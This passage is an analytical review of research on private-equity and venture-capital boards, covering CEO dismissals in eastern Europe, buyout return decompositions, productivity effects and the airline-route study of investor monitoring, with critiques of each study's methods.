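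In the remaining pairs, where the buyout had kept its chief executive, the coefficients were –0.01 for the listed companies and about zero for the buyouts. The buyout coefficients were therefore much the same in both groups, and nearly all of the contrast came from the listed companies. But a listed board has no reason to behave differently because a similar company changed its chief executive during a buyout. With only 124 annual observations in the sample, the result may reflect a few listed companies more than the behavior of buyout boards.

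Cornelli and Karakaş also tested whether putting more of the fund's employees on the board lowers turnover. Because funds send more people to troubled companies, they used the share of outside directors before the buyout as an instrument. They reason that complex companies have more outside directors and are harder to oversee, so the fund later sends more people to them. A company's complexity is the same before and after the buyout, so it shouldn't cause turnover to change.

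With this instrument, more fund employees on the board meant a larger fall in turnover. There are good reasons to doubt the estimate:

- **The instrument is weak.** It predicts the fund's share of seats with t-statistics of about 1.9 to 2.3. With a single instrument, the usual measure of strength is the square of that number, here about 4 to 5, and a common rule of thumb asks for at least 10.
- **The effect is too large to believe.** The coefficient of –1.63 implies that raising the fund's share of seats by 10 percentage points would cut annual turnover by 16 points. The whole rate before the buyout was only 14.5%.
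- **Outside directors may affect the outcome directly.** The outcome is turnover after the buyout minus turnover before it. If boards with many outsiders replaced more chief executives before the buyout, turnover would fall once the outsiders left, whatever the fund's employees did.

The same instrument links more fund employees to higher profits on some measures, and the same doubts apply. Greater knowledge could plausibly explain why buyout boards are more patient, but the British data can't establish this without some record of what the directors knew.

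### What directors knew about the chief executive

Such records exist for a different set of fund-backed companies. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a public bank that invests in formerly communist countries, put money into 43 private funds there. Its staff wrote a confidential report on each portfolio company twice a year, using interviews, site visits, accounts and the funds' own notes of board meetings. Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist used these reports in *Monitoring Managers* (2012) to follow 473 companies in 19 countries from 1993 to 2010. The figures here come from that working paper, and the *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2013.

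Most of these companies were not buyouts. The median fund held 26% of the shares, and most of the money went into expanding private companies or starting new ones. The funds had representatives on the boards but usually couldn't outvote the other shareholders. Most of the fund managers came from the United States and Britain, and Cornelli and colleagues expect that they approached board work much as they did at home.

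The reports are unusually clear about who left and why. Boards dismissed 181 of the companies' 665 chief executives, and only 11 chief executives left voluntarily. Companies stayed with their fund for an average of 5.6 years, and 31% of them dismissed at least one chief executive in the period covered.

Cornelli and colleagues measured hard information, which outsiders can verify, by scoring each company's results against the budget agreed by its board and chief executive. A score of 1 meant that the company had fallen far short of its budget, 3 that it had met it, and 5 that it had far exceeded it. For soft information, they recorded whether directors considered the chief executive incompetent or badly suited to the company, criticised particular decisions, or blamed bad luck. They counted a warehouse fire as bad luck, and hedging against a rise in the Polish currency shortly before it fell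 as an honest mistake.

Directors often judged chief executives in ways that financial results alone wouldn't have justified. In 46% of the cases where directors first called a chief executive incompetent, the company had met or beaten its budget the year before. After 89% of missed budgets, directors did not go on to call the chief executive incompetent. The well-informed board in the example behaves the same way.

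Directors' opinions also predicted dismissals. A chief executive had a 6.8% chance of losing the job in an average year. That chance rose by 30.6 percentage points if the directors had called the chief executive incompetent the year before, and by 8.5 points for each one-point drop in the budget score. A judgment of incompetence therefore raised the chance of dismissal about as much as a drop of three and a half points on the five-point budget scale. Boards didn't dismiss chief executives for bad luck or honest mistakes, whereas research on large American listed companies has found that their boards are more likely to replace a chief executive when the whole industry does badly.

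The comparison between opinions and budgets isn't entirely fair, because some of the comments that count as soft information already mention that a replacement is on the way, so they record part of the decision they are used to predict. Still, the directors' opinions seem to have contained real information. Directors complained about incompetence just as often before they had the legal power to dismiss anyone as afterwards, which suggests that they weren't inventing reasons for decisions already made. Chief executives who stayed on after such a complaint also tended to do worse later, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

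Directors said much less about misconduct. Cornelli and colleagues found complaints about shirking, lax cost control, self-dealing or empire-building in a few dozen cases at most, and these complaints didn't noticeably raise the chance of dismissal. They think the chief executives' financial incentives kept such behaviour rare. The directors may also have missed some of it, since chief executives tend to hide misconduct from the board, and the bank's reports depended heavily on what the funds knew.

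### What happened when boards gained the power to dismiss

At first, the law in these countries let only a shareholders' meeting remove a chief executive. In one Polish company, the fund moved to dismiss the management, but the other shareholders voted the motion down. Thirteen of the 19 countries later let boards dismiss the chief executive without a shareholder vote, starting in different years.

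Boards used the new power immediately. They had dismissed 3.2% of chief executives a year in the five years before the reform. The rate jumped to 13.3% in the year the law took effect and then averaged about 9%. Five other countries merely let shareholders give the board this power by amending the company's charter. None of the companies in the study did so, and dismissals in those countries didn't increase.

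The reform also made dismissal depend more on opinions of the chief executive's competence. A judgment of incompetence raised the chance of dismissal by about 22 percentage points before the reform and about 49 afterwards, while the effect of missing the budget stayed the same. Cornelli and colleagues think this is because directors can show a missed budget to any shareholder but may struggle to convey what they have seen of a chief executive to people who weren't there. Funds with a majority of the shares had never needed to persuade anyone, and the reform didn't change how they acted on their opinions. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if its directors learned something worrying from direct contact with staff but had to convince distant owners before acting on it.

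The reforms also offer a way to test whether dismissals help. Boards dismiss chief executives in companies that are already in trouble, and those companies would probably have done worse anyway. This may be why dismissals look slightly harmful in a simple comparison of companies. After a dismissal, the chance that the fund would sell or list the company in the same year or the following two was 3.8 percentage points lower than otherwise. The average chance was 41%.

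Using the reforms as an instrument reverses the result. In this estimate, dismissing the chief executive nearly doubles the chance of a sale or listing and raises the chance of a profitable one by a factor of 1.7. It also improves the company's budget score by about 1.6 points in the next year, enough to turn a missed budget into a beaten one. The budget score is a less reliable measure than a profitable sale, because a new chief executive may negotiate an easier budget, while a profitable sale is harder to achieve by lowering expectations.

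This instrument is much stronger than the one in the British study, but it is still valid only if the reforms affected companies solely by making dismissals easier. The reforms raised the annual chance of dismissal by about 7.5 percentage points. In the simplest form of the method, the estimated effect of a dismissal is the improvement after the reforms divided by 0.075, or about 13 times the improvement. If the reforms also helped companies in some other way, that benefit would be multiplied by about 13 too.

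Cornelli and colleagues looked for such other benefits in several ways. The companies did better only after the new law took effect. If fear of dismissal had made chief executives work harder, the improvement should have begun when newspapers first reported that the law was coming. The improvement also appeared only where the fund had a minority stake, whereas a better business climate in the country should have helped majority-owned companies as well. These checks make the causal explanation quite convincing, though they can't exclude every alternative.

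The effect may be smaller in countries where boards have long been able to dismiss the chief executive. The estimate depends on dismissals that the reforms made possible. Many of those chief executives had probably stayed in office only because the board couldn't remove them, so replacing them would bring large gains. A board that has always had the power would usually have removed the worst ones already, so its next dismissal might achieve much less. The study also has no comparison group of companies without fund backing, so it shows that fund-backed boards used soft information well, but not how much better they used it than other boards.

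### Where the replacements come from

A dismissal helps only if the board can find someone better. Companies in large American buyouts usually hire new chief executives from outside. In the 192 deals that Gompers and colleagues studied, 76% of the first new chief executives were external hires, and 68% had never worked for the company as an executive or sat on its board. An earlier study of the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, found that 72% of new chief executives were promoted from within and only 20% were complete outsiders.

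Almost 79% of the external hires had worked in the same industry. Two thirds came directly from a listed company, and very few came from the private-equity firm itself. Gompers and colleagues conclude that these investors care a great deal about knowledge of the industry and rather little about knowledge of the particular company.

They suggest several reasons for the difference from the S&P 500. Larger companies may have more talented people to promote. Listed boards may also be too reluctant to look outside, or funds may be more willing to pay enough to recruit an outsider. Gompers and colleagues estimate that chief executives in their buyouts earned an average of $9 million to $17 million a year, depending on how much equity they received, compared with $6 million to $7 million at listed companies of similar size. Poor results before the buyout don't seem to explain the difference, since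 the companies that funds took private had performed about as well as their industries. The British interviews suggest another possibility. If buyout boards neglect the people below the chief executive, they will often have nobody ready to promote.

Buyouts that brought in an external chief executive within the first year returned 3.1 times the fund's equity on average, while those that did so after more than two years returned 2.15 times. This doesn't show that the second group should have acted sooner, because funds often plan an early replacement before they buy, whereas a late one usually means something has gone wrong. Deals that never changed chief executive returned 2.85 times, presumably because funds have little reason to replace anyone when a deal is going well.

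## Do buyouts improve company performance, and how much of that is the board?

A fund can triple its money even when the company's value rises by much less. In the earlier example of a $1,000 million company bought with $300 million of equity, a 60% rise in the company's value would triple the fund's money, ignoring interest. So how much funds earn, whether their companies run better and what the board contributes are separate questions. There is plenty of research on returns, a fair amount on company performance and very little on the board's contribution.

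Returns vary widely between funds. *Corporate Governance and Value Creation* (Acharya, Gottschalg and colleagues, 2011) describes a study by Kaplan and Schoar of 746 funds from 1985 to 2001. After fees, the median fund earned only about 80% of the S&P 500's return, but the median among the largest and longest-established firms was about 150%. Other researchers have warned that the data may leave out unsuccessful funds, and that even the established firms might not have beaten the market if those funds were included. *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent research in which buyout funds earn a positive return after adjusting for risk.

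Companies may improve even if investors earn poor returns, because the gain can go to the private-equity firm in fees or to the previous owners through a high sale price. Acharya and colleagues cite research on 177 British listed companies that went private between 1997 and 2003, whose shareholders received a 40% premium.

### Removing the debt and the sector from a deal's return

Acharya and colleagues tried to measure how much of a deal's return comes from the company itself. They studied 395 deals that 37 large, established firms made in Western Europe between 1991 and 2007. Fourteen firms supplied 110 of the deals, and the other 285 came from the track records that funds show to potential investors. The figures here come from the 2011 draft of the paper, which the *Review of Financial Studies* published in 2013. Two of the researchers, Acharya and Conor Kehoe, had also worked on the 2008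 interviews with British directors.

For each deal they calculated the *internal rate of return*, which is the constant annual rate at which the fund's money would have had to grow to produce what it took out. They then worked out what the company would have returned if it had had no debt. If $R_L$ is the fund's annual return, $D/E$ the ratio of debt to equity, $r$ the interest rate and $t$ the tax rate, the return without debt is

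$$R_U=\frac{R_L+r(1-t)\,D/E}{1+D/E}.$$

They did the same for listed companies in the same sector and called the difference between the two results *abnormal performance*. Here is a made-up deal, with an interest rate of 5% and a tax rate of 20%, so that debt costs 4% after tax:

| | Bought company | Listed companies in its sector |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return to shareholders | 40% | 10% |
| Debt divided by equity | 2 | 0.5 |
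| Return without debt | (40 + 4 × 2) / 3 = 16% | (10 + 4 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 8% |

Of the fund's 40% return, 8 percentage points are abnormal performance, 10 are what shareholders in the sector earned anyway, and 22 count as the effect of the extra debt. Those 22 points include 1.5 points of tax savings, because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit.

However, 16 of those 22 points come from multiplying the abnormal performance by the company's debt (8 × 2). If the company had only matched its sector, the fund would have earned 16% with the same debt, instead of 40%. Debt magnifies both good and bad performance, so a large "debt effect" can depend on the company having done well.

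In the real deals, the average return was 56.1% a year before fees. Abnormal performance contributed 19.8 percentage points, the sector 8.5 and the extra debt 27.9. (The paper's introduction gives 16 points for the sector, but the parts add up only with the 8.5 in the detailed results.) Although the extra debt accounts for half the return, most of those 27.9 points probably wouldn't have existed if the companies had only matched their sectors, because debt magnifies the return from abnormal performance. Debt averaged 2.2 times equity at purchase and 0.8 times at sale, or about 1.5 times over the life of a deal, so it would have added about 1.5 times 19.8, or 30 points, to that return. This is a rough calculation, since multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging the products.

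Luck with the sector doesn't explain the result either. For companies bought between 1998 and 2000, shareholders in the same sectors earned only 0.7% a year, yet the deals had abnormal performance of 16.5%.

The 19.8% is probably too high as a guide to buyouts in general. Acharya and colleagues had to assume at least part of the cost of debt for most deals. In the 67 deals for which they found the actual cost, abnormal performance averaged 11.0%. The assumption can't account for the difference, because changing the interest rate by one point moves the result by less than a point. They suggest that the average is lower because cost data exist mostly for later deals and abnormal performance declined over time. But the decline wasn't steady in their breakdown by period. Abnormal performance fell from 32.2% for deals made in 1991–93 to 16.5% for 1998–2000, then rose to 24.7% for 2003–07. The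 last figure may be inflated, because funds had already sold nearly all the companies in the sample, and a company bought in 2005 and sold by 2008 was more likely than most to be a success.

Investors in the funds also received much less than 56%. The 48 sampled funds with publicly reported returns averaged 24.9% a year after fees. The gap comes partly from the fees and partly from using a simple average of deals, which gives a small, quick success the same weight as a large, slow disappointment.

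### Do the companies run better?

Even with the effect of debt removed, a return can come from buying cheaply and selling at a good moment, so Acharya and colleagues also looked at the companies' accounts. They measured profit as EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which doesn't depend on how a company finances itself. In 255 deals, EBITDA rose by 1.4% of sales while the fund owned the company, compared with 0.5% at the typical listed company in the sector. Sales grew by 7.9% a year, against 7.5% in the sector, a difference that is not statistically significant. The ratio of company value to EBITDA rose by 1.3, against 0.15 in the sector.

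So the companies became slightly more profitable, and their valuation multiples rose considerably. In deals without major acquisitions, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2.1 more percentage points of abnormal performance, and each extra point on the multiple with 2.5. The typical deal gained about one point on both measures, which corresponds to 4.6 percentage points of abnormal performance. Acharya and colleagues note that this is nearly a third of the median abnormal performance of 15.4%.

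More than half of that third comes from the multiple, the price the next owner was willing to pay. The paper assumes that buyers' expectations are rational, and therefore that a higher multiple means better prospects. But buyers also pay more when credit is cheap or when they are too optimistic. The margin alone, the clearest sign of a better-run company, accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

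American studies of the same period found even less improvement. Acharya and colleagues report that Guo, Hotchkiss and Song examined 94 American listed companies that went private between 1990 and 2006, and found gains in operating performance statistically no different from those of comparable companies. Leslie and Oyer studied 144 American buyouts from 1996 to 2004 and found weak or no evidence of higher profitability or efficiency. Research on 1980s buyouts had been more favourable. Kaplan found in 1989 that margins improved by between 1.4 and 3.8 points.

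In the largest American study, Davis and colleagues identified 9,794 buyouts between 1980 and 2013 and linked about 6,000 of them to confidential census records. Their main results cover about 3,600 companies bought by 2011. They compared each one with companies that no fund ever bought, matched by industry, year, and approximate size and age. The table shows the estimated effect over the first two years, in percentage points relative to the matched companies. Organic employment excludes jobs gained or lost because the company bought or sold businesses.

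| Previous owner | Total employment | Organic employment | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | +14.9 | +4.7 | +10.8 |
| Stock-market shareholders | −11.9 | −10.6 | +28.4 |
| A larger company selling a division | −0.2 | −5.3 | −6.3 |
| Another private-equity fund | +10.6 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| **All buyouts** | **−1.8** | **−2.3** | **+7.6** |

The jobs figures are more reliable. Listed companies usually cut jobs after a buyout, while privately owned companies usually add them, although about two thirds of that growth comes from acquisitions. These effects nearly cancel out, so the average for all buyouts is a poor guide to any particular one. Davis and colleagues think the difference arises because listed companies with scattered shareholders have more waste to cut, whereas private companies may need professional management or easier access to capital.

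The productivity figures are much less certain because many companies' revenue is missing from the records. Davis and colleagues describe the average gain as large, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +18 points. For listed companies it runs from about −3 to +60. Only the gain for privately owned companies is clearly different from zero. More than 80% of the estimated average gain comes from faster revenue growth rather than fewer workers. Revenue per worker also rises if a company charges more, and the census data can't separate higher prices from higher output. However, Davis and colleagues cite a study of retail and consumer-goods buyouts in which sales grew because of new products and locations, not higher prices.

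Factory data measure efficiency more directly. *Private Equity, Jobs, and Productivity* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2014) measured manufacturers' output relative to all their inputs, including equipment and materials. Buyouts raised this measure by about 2.1 points, mainly because the companies closed their less productive plants faster and opened more productive ones. Earnings per worker fell. Buyout boards lead on strategic choices such as which plants to close and open, but a chief executive under heavy pressure to repay debt might make the same choices without much help from the board.

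Surveys of day-to-day management point to a more modest advantage. *Do Private Equity Owned Firms Have Better Management Practices?* (Bloom, Sadun and van Reenen, 2015) scored management practices at more than 15,000 companies. Companies owned by private-equity funds scored higher than those owned by families, governments or other private owners, and about as well as listed companies. The private-equity-owned companies were strong at hiring, firing, pay and promotion, and even stronger at monitoring operations and continuously improving them. An earlier version of the study, covering more than 4,000 manufacturers, found similar results, with a lead over listed companies too small to be statistically significant.

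The survey compares companies at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the funds improved management. They may have bought badly managed companies and made large improvements to bring them up to the level of listed ones, or they may have bought companies that already had good managers and added nothing.

In these studies, the evidence that buyouts improve performance is stronger for privately owned companies than for listed ones. This fits poorly with the argument that engaged boards outperform ordinary boards, because the board's effect should be easiest to see when a listed company is taken private and replaces its part-time board with one that the fund runs. But Guo and colleagues found no clear operating gain in those deals, and the large estimate from Davis and colleagues is too imprecise to settle the matter. In a family company, a buyout may bring the first outside directors,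 but it also brings capital and professional managers, which could explain the gains even if the board had no effect.

### Debt, shares, tax and selection

Abnormal performance excludes the way debt mechanically magnifies returns, but it still includes gains from debt's effect on managers' behaviour. If managers cut waste because they have to pay interest, the saving counts as abnormal performance, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge. Jensen thought this effect would make buyouts work.

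Some evidence suggests that debt isn't the whole explanation. Davis and colleagues measured how tight credit was by the gap between the interest rate on risky corporate bonds and a standard short-term rate. When that gap was one standard deviation wider, the productivity gain from buyouts was about 26 points larger. Buyouts use less debt when credit is tight, so if debt were the main cause of better performance, the gain should have been smaller. Davis and colleagues suggest that funds rely on financial engineering when borrowing is cheap and have to improve the company when it isn't. Funds might also choose better companies when money is scarce. The result isn't very robust. It disappears when Davis and colleagues compare recessions with other years instead of using the interest-rate gap, and they can't rule out that a different mix of funds and deals was responsible.

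This finding doesn't necessarily predict larger gains from buyouts since 2022, when central banks raised interest rates sharply. Davis and colleagues measured the extra interest that risky companies pay, which a general rise in rates may not change. Their main analysis, published in 2025, also ends with deals from 2011, so it is more useful for understanding why averages for buyouts can mislead than for judging how today's private-equity firms perform.

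Tax savings can raise a fund's return, and they belong to the debt part of the decomposition. A study of the 177 British deals mentioned above listed tax savings, better incentives and the market's undervaluation of the companies among the main sources of shareholders' gains. Tax can't directly explain higher EBITDA margins or revenue per worker, because both are measured before tax.

Managers' shares are harder to rule out as an explanation. Managers get them at about the same time as the new board arrives, so comparing buyouts with listed companies can't separate the two effects. The British management buyouts, which had no fund on the board, could help separate them, but the performance tests by Cornelli and Karakaş cover only fund-backed deals.

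The remaining alternative explanation is selection, meaning that the funds chose companies that would have improved anyway. Acharya and colleagues argue that the buyouts caused the operating gains they found, since the companies had been performing like the rest of their sectors before the purchase. They could check this for only 69 companies, and only for the change over one year. Sales had grown by 5.9% in those companies and 6.5% in their sectors, and margins had barely moved in either. This makes it less likely that the funds bought companies after an unusually bad year and waited for them to recover.

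It doesn't rule out that the funds could see an improvement coming. Acharya and colleagues concede this, but doubt that a fund could regularly know more about a company's future than the seller and all the rival bidders. The matching by Davis and colleagues doesn't rule it out either.

### Evidence about the directors themselves

If directors matter, different directors should get different results. Acharya and colleagues recorded the career of the partner who led each deal. In 95 of 295 deals, the lead partner had worked in industry or as a management consultant. Most of the others were former bankers or accountants. According to Cornelli and Karakaş, the partners who sit on a company's board are usually the ones in charge of it, so comparing lead partners is indirectly a way to compare directors.

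Neither the former managers and consultants nor the finance partners did better overall. In deals without major acquisitions, abnormal performance averaged 22.4% under former managers and consultants and 16.4% under finance partners. The former managers and consultants also improved profit margins by about 2.6 points more in these deals. In deals that relied on acquisitions, the finance partners did better, averaging 20.9% abnormal performance against 12.9%.

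The firms hardly seem to have matched partners to the deals that suited them. Former managers and consultants led 34% of the deals without major acquisitions and 30% of the others. This makes the comparison a little more like an experiment, and also suggests that the firms were missing an opportunity by not matching them more closely. Acharya and colleagues found no sign that either group was better at picking sectors.

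However, a lead partner does much more than sit on the board, and may also have found the company, negotiated the price and arranged the loans. The result is good evidence that the people matter and that experience of running a business is useful for some jobs but not all, but it can't show how much of their influence came from their work on the board.

How many companies those people look after may also matter. Davis and colleagues found that employment grew more slowly in the companies of private-equity firms that had rapidly increased their number of deals. They had expected such problems because experienced partners are scarce, and a firm that buys too many companies may give each one less attention. That fits the British interviews, in which each company took up about a fifth of a director's working year. But slower job growth doesn't necessarily mean worse performance, and a firm that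 expands quickly may also be buying worse companies.

Davis and colleagues also found that differences in job growth between buyout firms tend to persist. If a buyout firm's companies grew their workforces organically by 10 percentage points more than similar companies over one five-year period, the companies it bought next would grow theirs by about 1.2 points more on average. The effect is small but statistically significant, and could come from the buyout firm's style of governance or from the kind of company it likes to buy.

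Only Cornelli and Karakaş tested the board's effect directly. They asked whether companies where the fund held a larger share of board seats improved more between the year before the buyout and the year before the fund sold. They again used the share of outside directors before the buyout as an instrument for the fund's share of seats.

With that correction, companies with more fund employees on the board had larger gains in profit margins and in operating profit relative to assets, but not in operating profit relative to sales. These results cover 56 to 67 deals. When Cornelli and Karakaş compared the companies with similar listed ones, the sample fell to 48 to 57 deals, and the link held only for profit margins, at the 10% significance level. Controlling for the amount of debt didn't change the results, which counts slightly against the idea that debt explains the link.

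The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. Taken literally, it implies that giving the fund one more seat on a board of six would raise the profit margin by 7 to 9 points relative to a similar listed company. In the much larger European sample, the buyout as a whole raised the margin by only about one point relative to the sector. The two studies define margins differently, but that can hardly explain the gap.

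Another problem with the instrument is that the complex companies that had many outside directors before the buyout may also have had more waste to remove, whoever sat on the board afterward. Profits would then have risen most at those companies, and the estimated effect of the fund's directors would include gains they didn't cause.

Other results from the same data are also inconsistent. Funds that Cornelli and Karakaş classified as active restructurers did better on one measure of profit and worse on another. In *Corporate Governance of LBOs*, a summary of an earlier draft, they reported some evidence that deals performed better when the chief executive was replaced at the outset, but in the later draft they described that evidence as mixed. With so few deals, fairly small changes in the data or the method can change the conclusion.

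A better test would need a record of what each fund planned for a company and who carried it out. *Value Creation in Private Equity* (Biesinger, Bircan and Ljungqvist, 2020) uses some of this material, confidential memos that funds wrote before buying companies, to separate the effects of ownership, selection and financial engineering. Isolating the board's effect would also require distinguishing what the directors did from what the executives, operating partners and consultants did.

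Until someone takes that step, the best evidence that a board can improve a company by its own decisions comes from the legal reforms in eastern Europe, which gave fund-backed boards the power to dismiss chief executives. Their companies then did better. Unlike a buyout, the reforms didn't add debt or give managers shares. But dismissal is only one part of a board's work, and the reforms don't show whether spending 54 days a year on a company, or leading its strategy, is worthwhile.

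## How involved are venture capitalists, and does their involvement improve results?

Buyouts change so much at once that we can't isolate the effect of the directors' time. Venture capital allows a cleaner test, because an investor may start visiting a start-up more often while the shares, the contract and the people stay the same. The best study of this kind suggests that involvement makes start-ups somewhat more innovative. However, venture capitalists spend much less time on each company than buyout directors reportedly do, and their results probably depend more on choosing good companies than on improving them.

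### How much time each company gets

For *What Do Venture Capitalists Do?*, Gorman and Sahlman (1989) mailed a questionnaire to 100 venture capitalists in late 1984 and received 49 replies. A typical respondent spent about half their time monitoring nine companies and sat on the boards of five. They spent about 80 hours a year on site with each of those five and 30 hours by phone, or about 14 eight-hour days in total.

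A much larger survey gives a somewhat higher figure. For *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) surveyed 889 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The respondents worked 55 hours a week on average, spent 18 of those hours with their portfolio companies, and typically held five board seats. If all 18 hours went to those five companies for 48 weeks a year, each company would get 173 hours, or about 22 eight-hour days. The true figure is probably lower, since many investors also hold stakes in companies whose boards they don't sit on.

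So a venture director seems to spend about as many days on a company as listed directors did in the 2008 British interviews (19), and less than half as many as buyout directors (54). The comparison is a little unfair to venture capitalists, because a day at a start-up with 20 employees covers far more of the business than a day at a FTSE 100 company. More than a quarter of the venture capitalists in the survey said they dealt with a portfolio company several times a week, another third said once a week, and fewer than one in eight said once a month or less.

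Most of this contact must be remote, because visits are much rarer. *How Does Active Involvement Benefit Investors?* (Fu, 2024) measured visits using mobile-phone location data from 2018 to early 2023. Fu assumed that a phone belonged to a venture firm's employee if it regularly appeared near the firm's office on working days, and counted a visit whenever such a phone spent at least 30 minutes near a portfolio company's office during working hours. By this measure, venture capitalists visited each company about 0.4 times a month, or roughly five times a year.

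The measure undercounts visits by missing phones that are switched off or have no suitable app running, and overcounts them by including people who were visiting someone else nearby. Fu also left out investments with no recorded visits, which raises the average. Still, the result is close to what investors themselves report. In a separate survey of 306 venture capitalists, described below, the median respondent reported six visits a year to each company.

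Venture capitalists don't visit more often because their time is limited, and each new board seat takes time from the others. If a partner held ten seats instead of five, the same 18 hours would leave each company less than two hours a week. Companies' demands also tend to conflict, since one that is running out of cash or losing its chief executive can't wait for the partner to finish with another.

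Taking fewer board seats is unattractive to a partner because venture investing is so unpredictable. Respondents in the survey by Gompers and colleagues said that 24% of their exits had lost money and only 9% had returned more than ten times the investment. A partner with two companies would quite likely miss the few large successes that pay for the failures. Hiring more partners instead would cost the firm money, and Fu found that larger firms visit each company less often.

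### What the investors do

Gompers and colleagues asked the firms how they help their companies:

| Kind of help | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Strategic guidance | 87% |
| Introducing later investors | 72% |
| Introducing customers | 69% |
| Operational guidance | 65% |
| Hiring board members | 58% |
| Hiring employees | 46% |

These are investors' descriptions of their own usefulness, and three of the four researchers had done consulting work for people who invest in venture capital. But the respondents don't seem to have exaggerated much. They reported that 15% of their exits were initial public offerings, and the figure for the same firms in a commercial database was 13%. When asked what had decided whether an investment succeeded, more than half put the management team first, and very few put their own contribution or the board first.

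An investor can do most of these things without being a director. Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and Xuan (2019) found in *More than Money* that venture capitalists get a board seat in 43.9% of cases. The lead investor in a financing round, who usually does most of the monitoring, gets one 61.5% of the time, and other investors 35%. A seat is more likely if the investor is based nearby, has a good track record, already knew the founders, or has a large network of managers and outside directors to recruit from. Ordinary venture funds get board seats at young start-ups far more often than the venture arms of large corporations.

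Companies with a venture capitalist on the board tend to hire managers from that investor's network. They are also more likely to be bought by another company the same investor has backed. Both patterns are strongest for successful, well-connected investors. Having a venture capitalist on the board made no such difference to the recruitment of outside directors, perhaps because investors who don't take a seat recommend someone they trust to fill it.

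Amornsiripanitch and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that such directors are valuable, but they didn't measure how the companies or the investments performed. The acquisitions are particularly hard to judge, because an investor who knows both companies may spot a good match that others would miss. That investor may also stand to gain on both sides of the deal, and might arrange a sale that suits the fund better than the founders.

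Investors give more attention to their weaker companies. In Fu's data, start-ups that never reached a valuation of $1 billion got about twice as many visits as those that later did. More than 70% of visits went to companies that eventually returned nothing. Fu's explanation, that struggling companies need more help, is plausible. A simple comparison would therefore make visits look harmful, as with board seats in the British buyouts.

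### New flights as an experiment

Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, avoided this problem by studying new airline routes. They combined records of American venture investments, patents and flights from 1977 to 2006, covering 22,986 companies and 3,158 lead investors. In 1,131 cases, a new route shortened the journey between a company and a lead investor that had already invested in it. These routes saved an average of 126 minutes per round trip, which could let an investor get home the same day.

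One of these companies was Anesta, a biopharmaceutical company in Salt Lake City whose investor, Flagship Ventures, was near Boston. Until 1988, the quickest trip between them required changing planes in Chicago, but then Delta introduced a direct flight. A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in Anesta's patents with the change at companies whose investors had no new route.

This design holds selection fixed because Flagship had chosen Anesta before the flight existed. If venture capitalists contributed only their ability to pick winners, an easier journey after 1988 would make no difference. Any effect must therefore come from something that happened after the investment.

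That something might be a local boom, since airlines add flights to cities that are doing well. To deal with this, Bernstein and colleagues compared companies within the same city and year. Another Salt Lake City company, Systemed, had an investor in New York and direct flights to New York throughout. If business in Salt Lake City was booming in 1988, Systemed should have benefited as well. They made the same adjustment for the investor's city, in case Boston was booming instead. In simplified notation, they estimated

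$$y_{ijt}=\beta T_{ijt}+\gamma X_{ijt}+a_{ij}+b_{c(i),t}+d_{c(j),t}+e_{ijt}.$$

Here $y$ is the outcome for company $i$ with investor $j$ in year $t$, and $T$ equals 1 after a new route shortens the journey between them and 0 before. $X$ is the company's age and stage of development. The term $a$ accounts for everything permanent about that company and investor, such as the distance between them, while $b$ and $d$ account for whatever happened that year in the company's city and the investor's city. The last term is random error. The coefficient $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the shorter journey, holding these other factors constant.

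The city terms also address much of the objection that a flight could bring customers as well as investors. Every company in Salt Lake City could use the new flight to Boston, so a general benefit would show up at all of them, while only those with a Boston investor would benefit from that investor's visits.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | +3.1% | 0.9 to 5.3% |
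| Citations per patent | +5.8% | 1.8 to 9.7% |
| Going public in a given year | +1.0 percentage points | 0.2 to 1.9 points |
| Going public or being sold in a given year | +1.4 percentage points | 0.2 to 2.5 points |

The last two effects are in percentage points a year, although they appear as percentages even in the paper's introduction. If a company had a 3% chance of going public in a given year, an increase of one percentage point would raise it to 4%, while a 1% increase would raise it to only 3.03%. MIT News' *Do venture capitalists matter?* describes the companies as "1.0 percent more likely" to go public, which makes the effect sound tiny.

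The 3.1% is an increase in the number of patents plus one. Bernstein and colleagues added one to each count before taking logs, because start-ups file no patents in most years and zero has no logarithm. If the whole effect came from companies filing one patent in a year when they would otherwise have filed none, it would amount to one extra patent for every 22 years of company life. That is small in absolute terms, but these companies averaged only 0.28 patents a year.

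The rise in citations suggests that investors did more than encourage companies to patent ideas they already had. If they had done only that, other inventors would normally have cited the additional patents less.

### How convincing is the result?

Several further tests support a causal effect on patents. Patenting showed no sign of improvement in the year before a route opened, and the effect became clear only a year or so afterwards, about as long as one would expect better advice to take. The result also held for routes created by airline mergers or new hubs, which no start-up or investor could have brought about. Travel-time savings of more than an hour had a clear effect and smaller savings did not, though the difference could be due to chance. The effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies.

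Bernstein and colleagues also looked at new routes that shortened the journey for investors other than the lead. Gorman and Sahlman found that venture capitalists spend ten times as many hours on a company when they are its lead investor, so a shorter journey for the others should matter much less. The estimated effects on patents and citations were slightly negative and statistically insignificant.

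The comparison is less reassuring for exits. The estimate for other investors was 1.4 percentage points a year, the same as for lead investors, though it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues describe all of these estimates as close to zero, but the exit estimate is not.

The exit result may partly reflect how the sample is constructed. Companies leave the sample once they go public or are sold, so a company that got a new route in 1990 can't have exited before then. Its earlier exit rate is therefore zero, and any later exit looks like an improvement. When Bernstein and colleagues restricted the sample to companies that got a new route at some point, the estimated effect on exits rose to 3.8 points. One would expect this bias to raise the estimate, because none of the comparison companies could have exited yet.

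One test suggests that the bias doesn't fully explain the increase in exits. Bernstein and colleagues replaced each company's real investor with a randomly chosen one in San Francisco, San Jose, Boston or New York. The same bias should have made new routes to these substitutes look helpful, but they found no improvement. Involvement may therefore make exits more likely, but the patent result is more reliable. The exit estimate was also twice as large, at 2.8%, in an earlier draft of the paper.

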